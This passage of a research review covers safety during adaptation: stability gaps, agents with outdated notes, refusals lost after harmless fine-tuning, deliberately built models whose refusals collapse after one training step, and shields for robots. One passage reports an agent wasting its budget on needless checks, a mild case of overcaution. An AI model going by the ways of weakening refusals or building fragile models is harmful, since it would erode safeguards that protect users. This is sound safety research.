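Much of what the network has learned survives the drop in accuracy. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) replaced the network's last layer, which turns the features extracted by earlier layers into an answer, with a simple rule that compares each image's features with the average features of every class. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, this reduced the largest drop in old-task accuracy from 54% of the earlier accuracy to 24%. With class averages computed from all the training data, the drop shrank to 14%. The network could apparently still tell the old classes apart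 when its last layer no longer named them correctly. The researchers tested only once per pass through the data, so they may have missed the deepest drops.

The gap also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained four algorithms to balance a simulated pole on a cart. The tasks had the same physics and reward, but each scrambled the observations differently. The agents kept full access to earlier tasks, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps early in each task, over 50 runs. Each algorithm's performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or fully.

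Pusch and colleagues then moved the weights in a straight line from their values before training on a new task to their values after it. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along nearly the whole line, even though it had dropped during training. As in the two-weight example, the weights could have changed along a path that largely avoided the drop, but ordinary training moved them along a different one.

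### Starting the new task gently

One remedy is to introduce the new task gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the old and new objectives:

J = (1 − α)·J_old + α·J_new

where α rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of updates. To measure the stability gap, they trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, two at a time, and gradually increased the weight of each new task's examples while keeping old ones in the mix. This substantially reduced the temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks.

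In the two-weight example, such a ramp makes the robot learn the new layout more slowly but keeps it safer while it learns. If the weight on the new loss rises from a quarter to one over the first four updates, the old loss peaks at 0.04 instead of 0.125. However, the new loss after the first update is 0.28 instead of zero.

Loss smoothing requires old data or a good estimate of the old objective, and someone has to choose when the ramp starts and how long it lasts. In other tests by Patil and colleagues, where the goal was only to learn the new task, a ramp that lasted all of training made performance clearly worse. If a shift comes without warning, the system also has to detect it before starting the ramp.

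*STABLE* (2026) sets a limit on how far the weights may drift from their old values. When the drift exceeds the limit, the method pulls the weights back harder, then eases the pull once training has settled. This improved retention of old tasks. However, a small drift in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in what a robot does near people.

Reducing the stability gap doesn't always improve the final network. The method in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) temporarily changes how strongly a network's units respond when a new task begins. It reduced the gap without improving final performance, so a test at the end of training would have found no benefit. The smaller drop in performance is still useful for a system that works while it learns.

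### What this implies for learned safety behaviour

If a network learned to keep its distance from people the same way it learned everything else, a stability gap could affect that behaviour too. Replaying examples of safe behaviour would then help the network recover it, but would not prevent the drop during the first updates. Those updates come at the start of the adaptation window, when the robot also has the least information about its new conditions. The drop should also be larger after larger shifts.

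The two-weight example also predicts a positive safety lag, since the new skill is ready before the old one recovers. But this assumes that safety is the old skill and that the two skills share a weight. If the new task requires the robot to keep its distance, the task's gradient will preserve that behaviour from the start.

These experiments on the stability gap measured accuracy or reward on old tasks, and none tested a safety behaviour. Patil and colleagues trained a language model on data meant to make it helpful and harmless, but scored it on following instructions and on general knowledge and reasoning. Coursey and colleagues saw violations rise when simulated robots began new tasks, which fits the pattern, but their curves cover only the current task, so they don't show what happened to safety on earlier ones.

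A direct test would be easy to run in simulation. Researchers could train a delivery robot to keep its distance in one layout, retrain it in another with full replay of the old data, and save a copy after each of the first few hundred updates. Testing every copy in both layouts would show whether violations rise in the old layout, where nothing has changed, and whether they are still high once deliveries in the new layout have recovered.

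## How do language-model agents recover from changes?

Language-model agents adapt to changes in two main ways. Many keep the model's weights fixed and revise saved notes, which the model reads when it starts a task. Others change the weights through further training, before or during use. A change in the environment can make the notes wrong, but it doesn't alter what the model learned in training, such as refusing dangerous requests. Further training can weaken those refusals, even when the training data have nothing to do with safety.

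### Agents that revise their notes

The most detailed evidence on saved notes comes from ReScopeBench, a test that Huang and colleagues ran on 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces. Each workplace has a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks, such as booking train tickets or dispatching emergency crews, for a total of 352. Every task starts a new conversation, so the agent carries over only its notes and searchable records of earlier tasks. Lookups and actions count toward a limit, so the agent cannot rediscover everything each time. Without notes, the average score of the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, fell from 81 out of 100 to 26.

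One to three times in each series, something changes without any announcement. After every task, another model compares the agent's notes with a private list of facts that are currently true. Huang and colleagues derive two measures from this. Update coverage is the percentage of the needed changes that the notes contain after the first affected task. Recovery timeliness is

100(L − τ + 1)/L

where L is the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the series. The notes are complete when they contain all the needed changes and everything that was right before and still is, and τ is the first task after which this is true. If it never happens, the score is 0.

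Suppose a delivery folder moves and an office agent's notes are complete after the third affected task. The agent scores 50 if the window has four tasks, 75 if it has eight, and 83 if it has twelve. ReScopeBench has windows of all three lengths, so the score is better for comparing models, which all face the same schedule, than for comparing workplaces.

| Model | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness | Facts about structure recorded | Rules recorded |
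|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.6 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.1 | 59.2 | 60.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 22.9 | 47.8 | 33.2 |

No model recorded more than 37.63% of the needed updates after the first affected task. Models with higher update coverage did not always recover sooner. GPT-6 Astra ranked second in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage.

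### Why notes stay out of date

Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which the notes had been right before the change. The share of correct replacements rose from 21.47% after the first affected task to 43%, 59% and 64.63% after the next three. The notes kept about 90% of the content that was still valid.

Much of the early delay probably occurred because agents had not yet encountered the changes. In a file-storage workplace, the researchers checked which of 122 changed facts the agents had looked up. After the first affected task, the agents had not yet looked up 101 of them. After the fourth, they had looked up all but four, and their notes were correct on 92. Of the other 26 facts they had looked up, 12 had never been correct in the notes, and 14 had been correct earlier but no longer were. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, wrote down the new folder identifiers but had dropped them two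 tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recorded the new identifiers in one file but left the old ones in another.

Such relapses are fairly common. Among 1,520 groups of facts that became complete with at least two tasks left, 10% became incomplete again within the next two. Recovery timeliness does not reflect these relapses because it counts only the first success.

Update coverage can also understate safety. In the file-storage workplace, GPT-5.5 tried to deliver to a folder that had moved and got an error. It wrote in its notes that the old entry was out of date and needed checking, and two tasks later it looked up the new folder and corrected the entry. The warning alone didn't count toward update coverage because the notes still lacked the right folder. But a similar warning about who may approve a payment might have been enough to prevent a violation.

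Some agents save programs as well as facts. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, tested an agent that revises its library of programs after every ten attempts. In a simulated navigation task, this raised the success rate from about 67% to nearly 100% and cut the cost to about an eighth. After a change, though, such an agent could keep using an outdated program until the next revision. The experiments did not measure safety.

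### Structure and rules

ReScopeBench distinguishes facts about a workplace's structure, such as where files are, from rules that actions must satisfy. Of the 20 models, 17 recorded rules less completely than structure, and the mean gap across all 20 was 4.79 points. In the 15 workplaces where nothing changed during the first eight tasks, the gap was 4.06 points after four tasks and 2.18 after eight. The gap after four tasks came entirely from rules that agents had never recorded correctly. Agents had also lost some facts and rules from their notes, but they had lost more about structure, which narrowed the gap slightly. Agents therefore seem to learn rules slightly later than structure, even without a shift.

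Of the 26 changes, 11 were to rules, four to structure, four to available resources, three to permissions and two to tools, and two were mixed. The researchers calculated how much better each agent did with notes than without. Changes in structure reduced this advantage by 36 points at the first affected task, but it had almost fully recovered by the fourth. Changes in tools reduced it by 37 points, and it was still 9 points down at the fourth task. There were only two tool changes, and they were in different workplaces from the structural ones, so the difference in recovery may have more to do with the tasks than with the kind of change.

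Resource changes caused the largest immediate drop in performance, 40 points. Changes to rules and permissions caused smaller drops at first, but they still made the notes inaccurate. In the four workplaces with 24 tasks, a rule change before task 17 lowered the share of rules recorded correctly in the notes by 16 points, while knowledge of structure barely changed.

Of the changes in ReScopeBench, the permission changes are the closest to changes in safety constraints. In the emergency-response workplace, some agencies lost the authority to request a dispatch, and in a finance workplace the approval chain changed. But these rules are only a proxy for safety constraints, because an agent that breaks one usually gets an error or fails the task, which makes obeying them part of being capable. In a real office, a payment without approval might go through, and skipping the approval would save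 time. ReScopeBench also scores finished work and saved notes rather than attempted breaches, and an agent can break a rule that its notes state correctly.

The closest thing to a count of breaches comes from two workplaces where the researchers traced every request. When the notes lacked something a request needed, agents made no attempt at 23% of requests and only unsuitable attempts at 5.2%. When the notes were complete, those figures were 3.7% and 0.6%. Incomplete notes therefore led to inaction far more often than to wrong actions.

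Checking for changes also uses resources that an agent may need for its task. In a medical-records task, agents had a budget of 17 units and four corrections to make. Each correction used two units and each check used five. All four agents that the researchers describe had the right information in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 made all four corrections without checking anything. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro made one check and still finished. GPT-5.4, whose notes included a warning that old record identifiers might no longer work, made three checks and had enough budget left for only one correction. Nothing had changed at that point, so the checks were wasted. After a real change in permissions, the same habit of checking could restore safety sooner but delay the recovery of capability.

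### Refusals after harmless training

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. They then measured how often it answered harmful requests unsafely and how well it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, where LoRA is a method that learns only a small addition to the existing weights.

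| Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

When the researchers trained all the weights, refusals collapsed while the model still had four-fifths of its MMLU score. It took much more training for that score to fall almost to 25%, the level expected from guessing. With LoRA, the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge while its rate of unsafe answers eventually rose to 45%, so a company that checked only for lost skill would have missed the rise.

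Not all fine-tuning has this effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on maths problems or medical questions mostly did not. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after maths training, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had kept its refusals after maths training in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The subject of the training data therefore does not reliably predict whether refusals will survive.

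The models apparently still recognise harmful requests after this training. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked about as well as before on activity at the end of the request in all 138 versions. On activity immediately before the answer, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The classifier can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and it was less accurate on requests from other sources.

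Guo and colleagues copied the activity of the original model's final layer into the fine-tuned model at the start of an answer, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The image networks in the previous section also kept much of their old knowledge even when their last layer no longer used it properly.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and applies methods that protect old skills. But in the stability-gap experiments, the old skill recovered because old examples stayed in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no refusals, so there is less reason to expect refusals to recover in the same way.

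### Safety and skill during the same training

Refusals can weaken very early in training. Among the runs Cao and colleagues tracked, those that ended with weakened refusals showed a median rise in compliance with harmful requests of 9 percentage points after 25 training steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The internal signal just before the answer had lost half its strength after 25 steps, so a drop in it might serve as an early warning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps, and others in which they held for several steps and then failed quickly.

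Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison between safety and skill in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA and measured task accuracy and harmful answers after each of five passes through the training data. Accuracy rose throughout in nearly all cases. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes, then improved without added safety examples. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, but the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, ended less safe.

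Taken at face value, this is a positive safety lag. Accuracy never fell, so its recovery time was zero, while safety took several passes to return. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples per run, less than one pass through any of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' datasets with checkable answers, so their runs may have ended before safety could start to recover. But when Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights for five passes through 5,000 examples, the model still answered 71% of harmful requests unsafely, so further training doesn't reliably bring refusals back.

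Some of the apparent loss of safety may also be a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way, and the automated judge classed many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that this counts a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Similarly, an hourly violation count can make an inactive agent look well behaved.

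*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a model that writes out its reasoning may refuse after reasoning harmfully, so a curve based only on final answers could instead show recovery too early. It recommends judging both the reasoning and the final answer, and also reporting how often the model answers at all, because a missing answer isn't a successful refusal.

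### Training on the model's own answers

Some methods update a language model on the questions it receives in use, without access to the right answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied one that samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common result as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. Like Tent, the image-network method in the previous section, it can strengthen a mistake because it has no outside check.

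The researchers tracked maths accuracy and safety in the same runs for five models. When the questions were all about maths, safety changed little in most cases. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy rose from 24% to 38%, while its rate of unsafe answers to one set of harmful requests went from 22% to 21%. Learning a new skill therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, even when it trains on its own answers.

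Mixing other requests into the maths questions had a larger effect. When the added requests were harmful, models that usually refused them tended to refuse even more often. But on one set, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave unsafe answers 82% of the time before training and 94% afterwards. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whichever behaviour already dominates.

The method may amplify the most uniform behaviour, even when it is not the most common one. In their own results, Qwen2.5 0.5B went from 74% unsafe answers on the same set to none. This is probably because the method counts votes by comparing the endings of the answers, and refusals tend to end in the same few words. If 20 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending, and the other 44 are harmful but all end differently, the refusals form the largest group and earn the reward.

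In these runs, greater safety came with smaller gains in maths. Llama 3.2 3B reached 31.5% on the maths questions when it trained on them alone, but only 18% to 22% with harmful requests in the mix. Some models began to give stock answers to unrelated problems. Adding harmless instructions also reduced the gain in maths, and it made all three models in that test more willing to comply with harmful requests.

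### How little retraining restores refusals

Models that lose their refusals during fine-tuning can regain them just as quickly. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, then brought unsafe answers back to 0% with ten safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50 safety examples. General skills mostly stayed the same, although one model lost more than ten percentage points on a reading test.

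Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only a single example to repair most models. The table shows results for models fine-tuned to summarise conversations. Each cell gives the figure before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after the repair.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Summarising score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 → 30.9 → 0.0 | 42.5 → 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 → 45.2 → 18.5 | 39.5 → 62.4 → 62.4 |
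| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 → 33.9 → 10.3 | 51.2 → 73.9 → 73.6 |

All three models gave fewer unsafe answers at the end than at the start, and they kept almost all of their new skill. In a test with a different task, unsafe answers fell from 12.4% to zero for GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples. On Llama 2 7B, the repair added only about a minute of computing time in one test. The researchers chose the example from a pool of 256 using an algorithm that also required harmful requests and task data, so the method needs more data than that one example.

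A low rate of unsafe answers could also mean that a model now refuses too much. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests mixing a few dozen of the original model's own refusals into the fine-tuning data, and measuring how many harmless requests the model then refuses. Otherwise, a repair may improve safety by removing capabilities that the task score doesn't measure.

These repairs suggest that safety can lag for a long time in a fine-tuned model even if refusals are easy to relearn. The retraining takes little time, but somebody may take longer to notice the loss and supply the missing examples, since the loss isn't visible in the customer's own data.

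### Why tests before an update are not enough

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing only a model's inputs and outputs before an update, however thoroughly, can't guarantee that the model will be safe afterwards. Different weights can produce the same answers, so two networks can answer every question identically and still respond differently to the same training.

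Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, and the output abx gives the same output for every x whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no test of outputs can tell these two versions apart before training. Both then take one training step towards an output of 0.9 at x = 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Each weight changes by −0.01 times the other weight. In the first network, both weights become 0.99, and the output at x = 1 falls from 1 to about 0.98. In the second, a hardly changes but b drops from 0.1 to 0, so the output becomes 0 for every input.

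Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built language models with this weakness. One version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers to 95% of a set of harmful requests, about the same as the ordinary version. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe answers to only 9%, while the ordinary version stayed at 97%. A training step on maths problems did little damage to safety, even in the fragile version.

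The researchers don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, and the ordinary models in their experiment were stable over one step. But Cao and colleagues saw refusals weaken in ordinary models within 25 steps, so developers have to run the safety tests after the update as well as before it. *Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the tests in every language the model will serve, including languages missing from the fine-tuning data. It also recommends using the same automated judge to score answers to harmless requests, to check whether the judge reacts differently to the new model's answers.

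## How can a system be kept safe while it adapts?

A safety test after an update detects a loss of safety only once it has happened. PID control of the penalty λ can shorten the unsafe period, resets can undo accumulated damage, and limited corrections to a frozen policy, like those of Jayasinghe and colleagues, keep changes small. But none of these stops a robot from braking too late on a floor that has just become slippery. Measures that can prevent this require different amounts of information about the change. A controller can slow the robot before a spill only if it has a forecast, and can recalculate the braking distance only after it detects the new friction, while a permanent speed cap requires neither a forecast nor detection.

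### Caution by default

A permanent speed cap of 1.2 metres per second would slow the warehouse robot even on dry concrete. Guarding against the worst case can also make a system useless. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, simulated a drone that had to pass five gates to reach a goal, with an unknown load on board and winds that reversed without warning. One safety filter they tested assumed the worst wind and drag within set bounds. With this filter, the drone avoided every obstacle in all 26 runs, but only because it left the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back.

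A system can also become less cautious as it gains experience. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter to keep simulated robots away from failures and from situations where their learned model is uncertain. As the robots collect data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter lets them go further. This cut failures about a hundredfold compared with established methods in a balancing task and a walking task. The method addresses violations caused by exploration, and it reduces capability somewhat early on. It may offer less protection after a shift, because a model trained for months on dry concrete can be confident but wrong about braking when the surface changes.

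*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a way to steer an agent towards familiar behaviour without changing its weights. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on recorded runs to predict actions and their results. The agent prepares for a task in three steps.

1. The network imagines several runs and estimates how common each step would be under its trained behaviour. A step with estimated frequency ρ has an "energy" of −log ρ, so rare steps have high energy.
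2. It selects the run whose highest energy is lowest, and uses the few steps leading up to that peak as a prompt.
3. It imagines more runs from this prompt and selects the one in which a Lyapunov-style score, derived from the energy, most often falls or stays level. Steps from that run become the prompt for acting in the real environment.

If the steps of one imagined run have frequencies of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, its energy peaks at 4.6. A second run with frequencies of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.05 peaks at 3.0, so the network selects the second run.

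Han and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated navigation tasks, with cost scaled so that the limit is 1. For an agent already trained to consider cost, average cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, and the number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three. Reward barely changed (0.389 before, 0.392 after), so the main drawback is the computing time that imagined runs take. But cost rose in three tasks, and the main tests did not include a change partway through a run.

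The method works because most of the recorded behaviour was safe, so familiarity is a good proxy for safety. It should help an agent that drifts into situations it never saw in training. It could do harm on the soapy floor, because late braking is familiar and the imagined runs would still show the robot stopping in time.

### Shields with an outdated model

Many shields rely on a control barrier function, a number h that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. For the warehouse robot, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus the braking distance:

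h = distance − v²/(2μg)

The shield permits an action only if

predicted next h ≥ (1 − α) · current h

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, h may shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never falls below zero if the predictions are right.

When the robot is half a metre from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second, h is 0.21 metres on dry concrete and −0.26 metres on soap. A shield that still uses the friction value for dry concrete calculates 0.21 metres on soap too, and lets the robot continue towards a collision.

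Such failures are common in tests. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026), a filter designed for a simpler car than the simulated one it controlled was unsafe in 29% to 35% of episodes. The paper's own filter learns the car's dynamics and counts a position as safe only if some emergency manoeuvre could still avoid a crash. With this filter, the car was unsafe on none of 200 new track layouts, compared with 12 when the planner drove without a filter.

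AL-Sunni and colleagues compared several ways to keep a shield's model up to date. Their own method holds 11,341 combinations of wind, drag and load, and checks how well each would have predicted the drone's last five steps (0.1 seconds). The shield then uses the best match. Five steps after a change, the comparison uses only observations from the new conditions.

| Filter | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Both |
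|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model without wind, drag or load | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| L1 adaptive control | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Best match over the last five steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True conditions supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The look-back filter lost nothing on this task, but the test favoured it because its candidates included the extra load, which changes how the drone responds to its motors. The three other adaptive filters treated every disturbance as an outside force. On a real drone in wind from a fan, the look-back filter stayed on the safe side of the boundary in all eight flights, while the same filter with a fixed model crossed it in six.

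Updating the shield's model addresses outdated estimates, but it can't protect the first action after a change. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) notes that a filter's model error can be observed only after the action, when the next state arrives. The warehouse robot travels 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. It may also learn little about the floor while rolling at constant speed, because the predictions for soap and concrete are then similar. One remedy, which AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested, is to satisfy the safety condition for every candidate that fits nearly as well as the best one. A rolling robot would then allow for soap until it had evidence that the floor wasn't soapy. In the drone simulations, the widest version of this rule raised the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

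Another remedy is a margin that grows with recent errors. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the current dynamics from recent experience and score each candidate action as

predicted safety distance − 2LΓ

where Γ is a bound on recent prediction errors and L is how fast the safety distance can change with the predicted state. Suppose L is 1 and an action should leave 0.40 metres of clearance. If Γ is 0.05, the score is 0.30 and the shield permits the action. If a shift raises Γ to 0.25, the score drops to −0.10 and the shield rejects it.

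Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with friction, mass, gravity and other properties between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them on values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5. The shield, combined with a safety term in training, gave a better balance of reward and violations than methods that received the true values. The extra checks made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to compute. But the properties changed only between episodes, so the test doesn't show how quickly the shield would respond to a change during an episode.

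Their guarantee is also weaker than it may sound:

long-run violation rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the accepted rate of prediction failures, 2% in the experiments, and ε reflects how often the shield can't find a safe action. Even with ε at zero, the bound permits 20 violations per 1,000 steps. Because this is a long-run average, many of those violations could occur just after a shift. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

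### Handing over to a fallback

Noticing a change is often easier than working out how to respond. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) points out that a system can measure how far a new situation is from familiar ones without learning which part of an action to correct, or in which direction. But that distance may be enough to trigger a switch to a simpler controller.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes such a switch for an electricity network. When the learned policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest operation for a single period within the network's limits. Engineers use past data to set the threshold so that it catches a chosen share of critical situations, such as 95%. Unlike the policy, the optimiser cannot plan beyond that period. Switching to it limits the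 harm from both outdated estimates and exploration, provided that the policy's uncertainty rises after a shift.

A poor fallback can be worse than none. In AL-Sunni and colleagues' drone test, every collision under the three other adaptive filters happened after the drone came near an obstacle and the filter could not find a command that met its conditions. The software then applied the original command, which steered the drone straight toward the goal without accounting for obstacles.

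Stopping isn't always a good fallback either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, found that the effect of holding still after a mid-task change varied between policies. The warehouse robot can usually stop, but a drone has to keep flying and a car on a motorway ramp has traffic behind it. So designers need to test the fallback under changed conditions too.

### Predicting whether a system can keep up

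A system with advance warning of a change could become more careful before it happens. Tomashevskiy proposes forecasting changes and checking whether the system could adapt to them in time, a property he calls adaptation feasibility.

1. A small network turns recent experience into a point in an abstract space, where similar conditions lie close together.
2. A second network forecasts where this point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points is A, the predicted size of the shift.
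3. From training runs, the designers collect the shifts after which the average violation rate stayed below a tolerated level over the next 1,000 steps. A high quantile of their sizes gives C, which is roughly the largest shift from which the agent has recovered in time.
4. If A/C exceeds 1, the method tightens the limit on risk:

risk limit = normal limit − k · max(0, A/C − 1)

5. A shield replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds the limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action qualifies.

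Suppose C is 2, the normal limit is 0.5 and k is 0.4. A predicted shift of 3 gives a ratio of 1.5 and lowers the limit to 0.3, so the shield now blocks an action with a predicted risk of 0.4. The ratio can also reduce the reward for risky actions, which affects what the agent learns.

Tomashevskiy tested both uses in the motorway-merging simulation, with ten random seeds and 20,000 training steps per run.

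| Method | Early violation rate | Peak rate | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Adjusted reward | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Adjusted reward and shield | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

The full method cut the early violation rate from 0.069 to 0.044, a difference well outside the 95% confidence intervals. Its early rate was also lower than that of the shield alone, but that difference was not well outside the intervals, and the shield alone had the lowest peak and tail rates. Adding the reward adjustment to the shield therefore had no clear benefit.

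The results show that the method reduces violations in constantly changing traffic. They don't show that it makes recovery from a shift safer, because each early window contains hundreds of further switches. C has the same problem because its recovery period is just as long, so it measures how much constant switching the agent tolerates.

Random switches are also a poor test of forecasting, because a network can learn how often the traffic changes but not when the next change will come. The experiment had no shield with a fixed limit for comparison, so the improvement may come mostly from shielding in general rather than from the forecasts.

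In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, fixed limits alone prevented almost all violations in the same simulation, and adaptive limits prevented most of the rest with a small further loss of reward. Tomashevskiy doesn't report task return for the adaptation-feasibility test, so how much the method reduces capability is unknown. A car that waited on the ramp for a very large gap might score well on all three safety measures.

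The adaptive limits combine three rules. One sets following distances and similar limits according to the current and predicted traffic, to keep the constraint itself from going out of date. Another uses a ratio like A/C to allow for slow adaptation. The third divides the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps:

limit per step = remaining budget / remaining steps

and lowers the result when predicted risk is high. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this kind of rule with a fixed shield, which has no record of how much cost the system has already incurred.

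The budget rule turns an average into a limit on each action, but that limit can be at its loosest when a shift arrives. With a budget of 10 over 200 steps, the limit starts at 0.05 per step. If the first 150 steps are quiet and use only one unit, the remaining 9 units are spread over 50 steps, and the limit rises to 0.18. Unless the forecast includes the spill, the robot then reaches it with a limit more than three times the original.

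### Overrides and penalties

A penalty makes a learning system less likely to choose an unsafe action, whereas an override blocks the action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose a heavily penalised action while it explores or after conditions change.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared the two directly. Their policies had to balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simple drone, and decide how long to hold each command before acting again. Longer holds save communication, so hold time was the measure of performance. Before each command, an override predicted the tilt at the end of the hold:

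predicted tilt = tilt + T · (tilting speed) + ½T² · (tilting acceleration)

where T is the hold time. Take a tilt of 2 degrees, a tilting speed of 10 degrees per second and an acceleration of 20 degrees per second squared. A hold of 0.3 seconds would end at 5.9 degrees, and one of 0.04 seconds at 2.4. With a limit of 5 degrees, the override would reject the longer hold and let a conventional backup controller act at the shortest interval.

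The alternative to the override was a penalty for the same predicted breach, weighted by an adjustable λ. With the penalty, up to 35% of the drone's decisions were violations, compared with none under the override. The override has no violations by design, because it replaces every command predicted to breach the tilt limit, but the drone's real tilt may still have exceeded that limit.

More surprisingly, the override also improved performance. Hold times were 21% to 52% shorter with the penalty than with the override. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the override's reliability, which lets a policy attempt long holds, whereas a policy trained with only a penalty has to be more cautious. An override also works without waiting for λ to rise, so it avoids that delay.

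The policies remained stable when the researchers changed the systems' mass by up to 30% without adjusting the override's settings. For the lighter cart and pole, the override took over in 14% of decisions and the hold time fell by 37%, so the change mainly reduced performance. But the mass stayed constant within each run. In a more complex drone simulation, the mathematical guarantee for the backup controller no longer held, and the penalty also produced no violations, so overrides do not always have an advantage.

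Shields can interfere with learning. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha, 2026) found that 4 of 10 training runs stalled because of "action aliasing", in which the shield turns different proposed actions into the same executed one, so the learner gets no signal about which proposal was better. A small penalty for each correction solved the problem. Because a shield intervenes most while the system is adapting, this effect could delay the recovery of capability.

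In a grid world with lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielded agents earned high rewards early with few violations, while an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The shields were calculated before training, so they would need to be recalculated if the lava moved.

Limits on the commands a system can issue, such as a speed cap or a block on payments, still work after most changes to the environment. They also work when violations are too rare to learn from or when the objective omits them. But they can block legitimate actions too, since an office agent without access to the payment system can't make any payments. And they don't prevent every danger, because a slow robot can still slide into someone if the floor is slippery enough.

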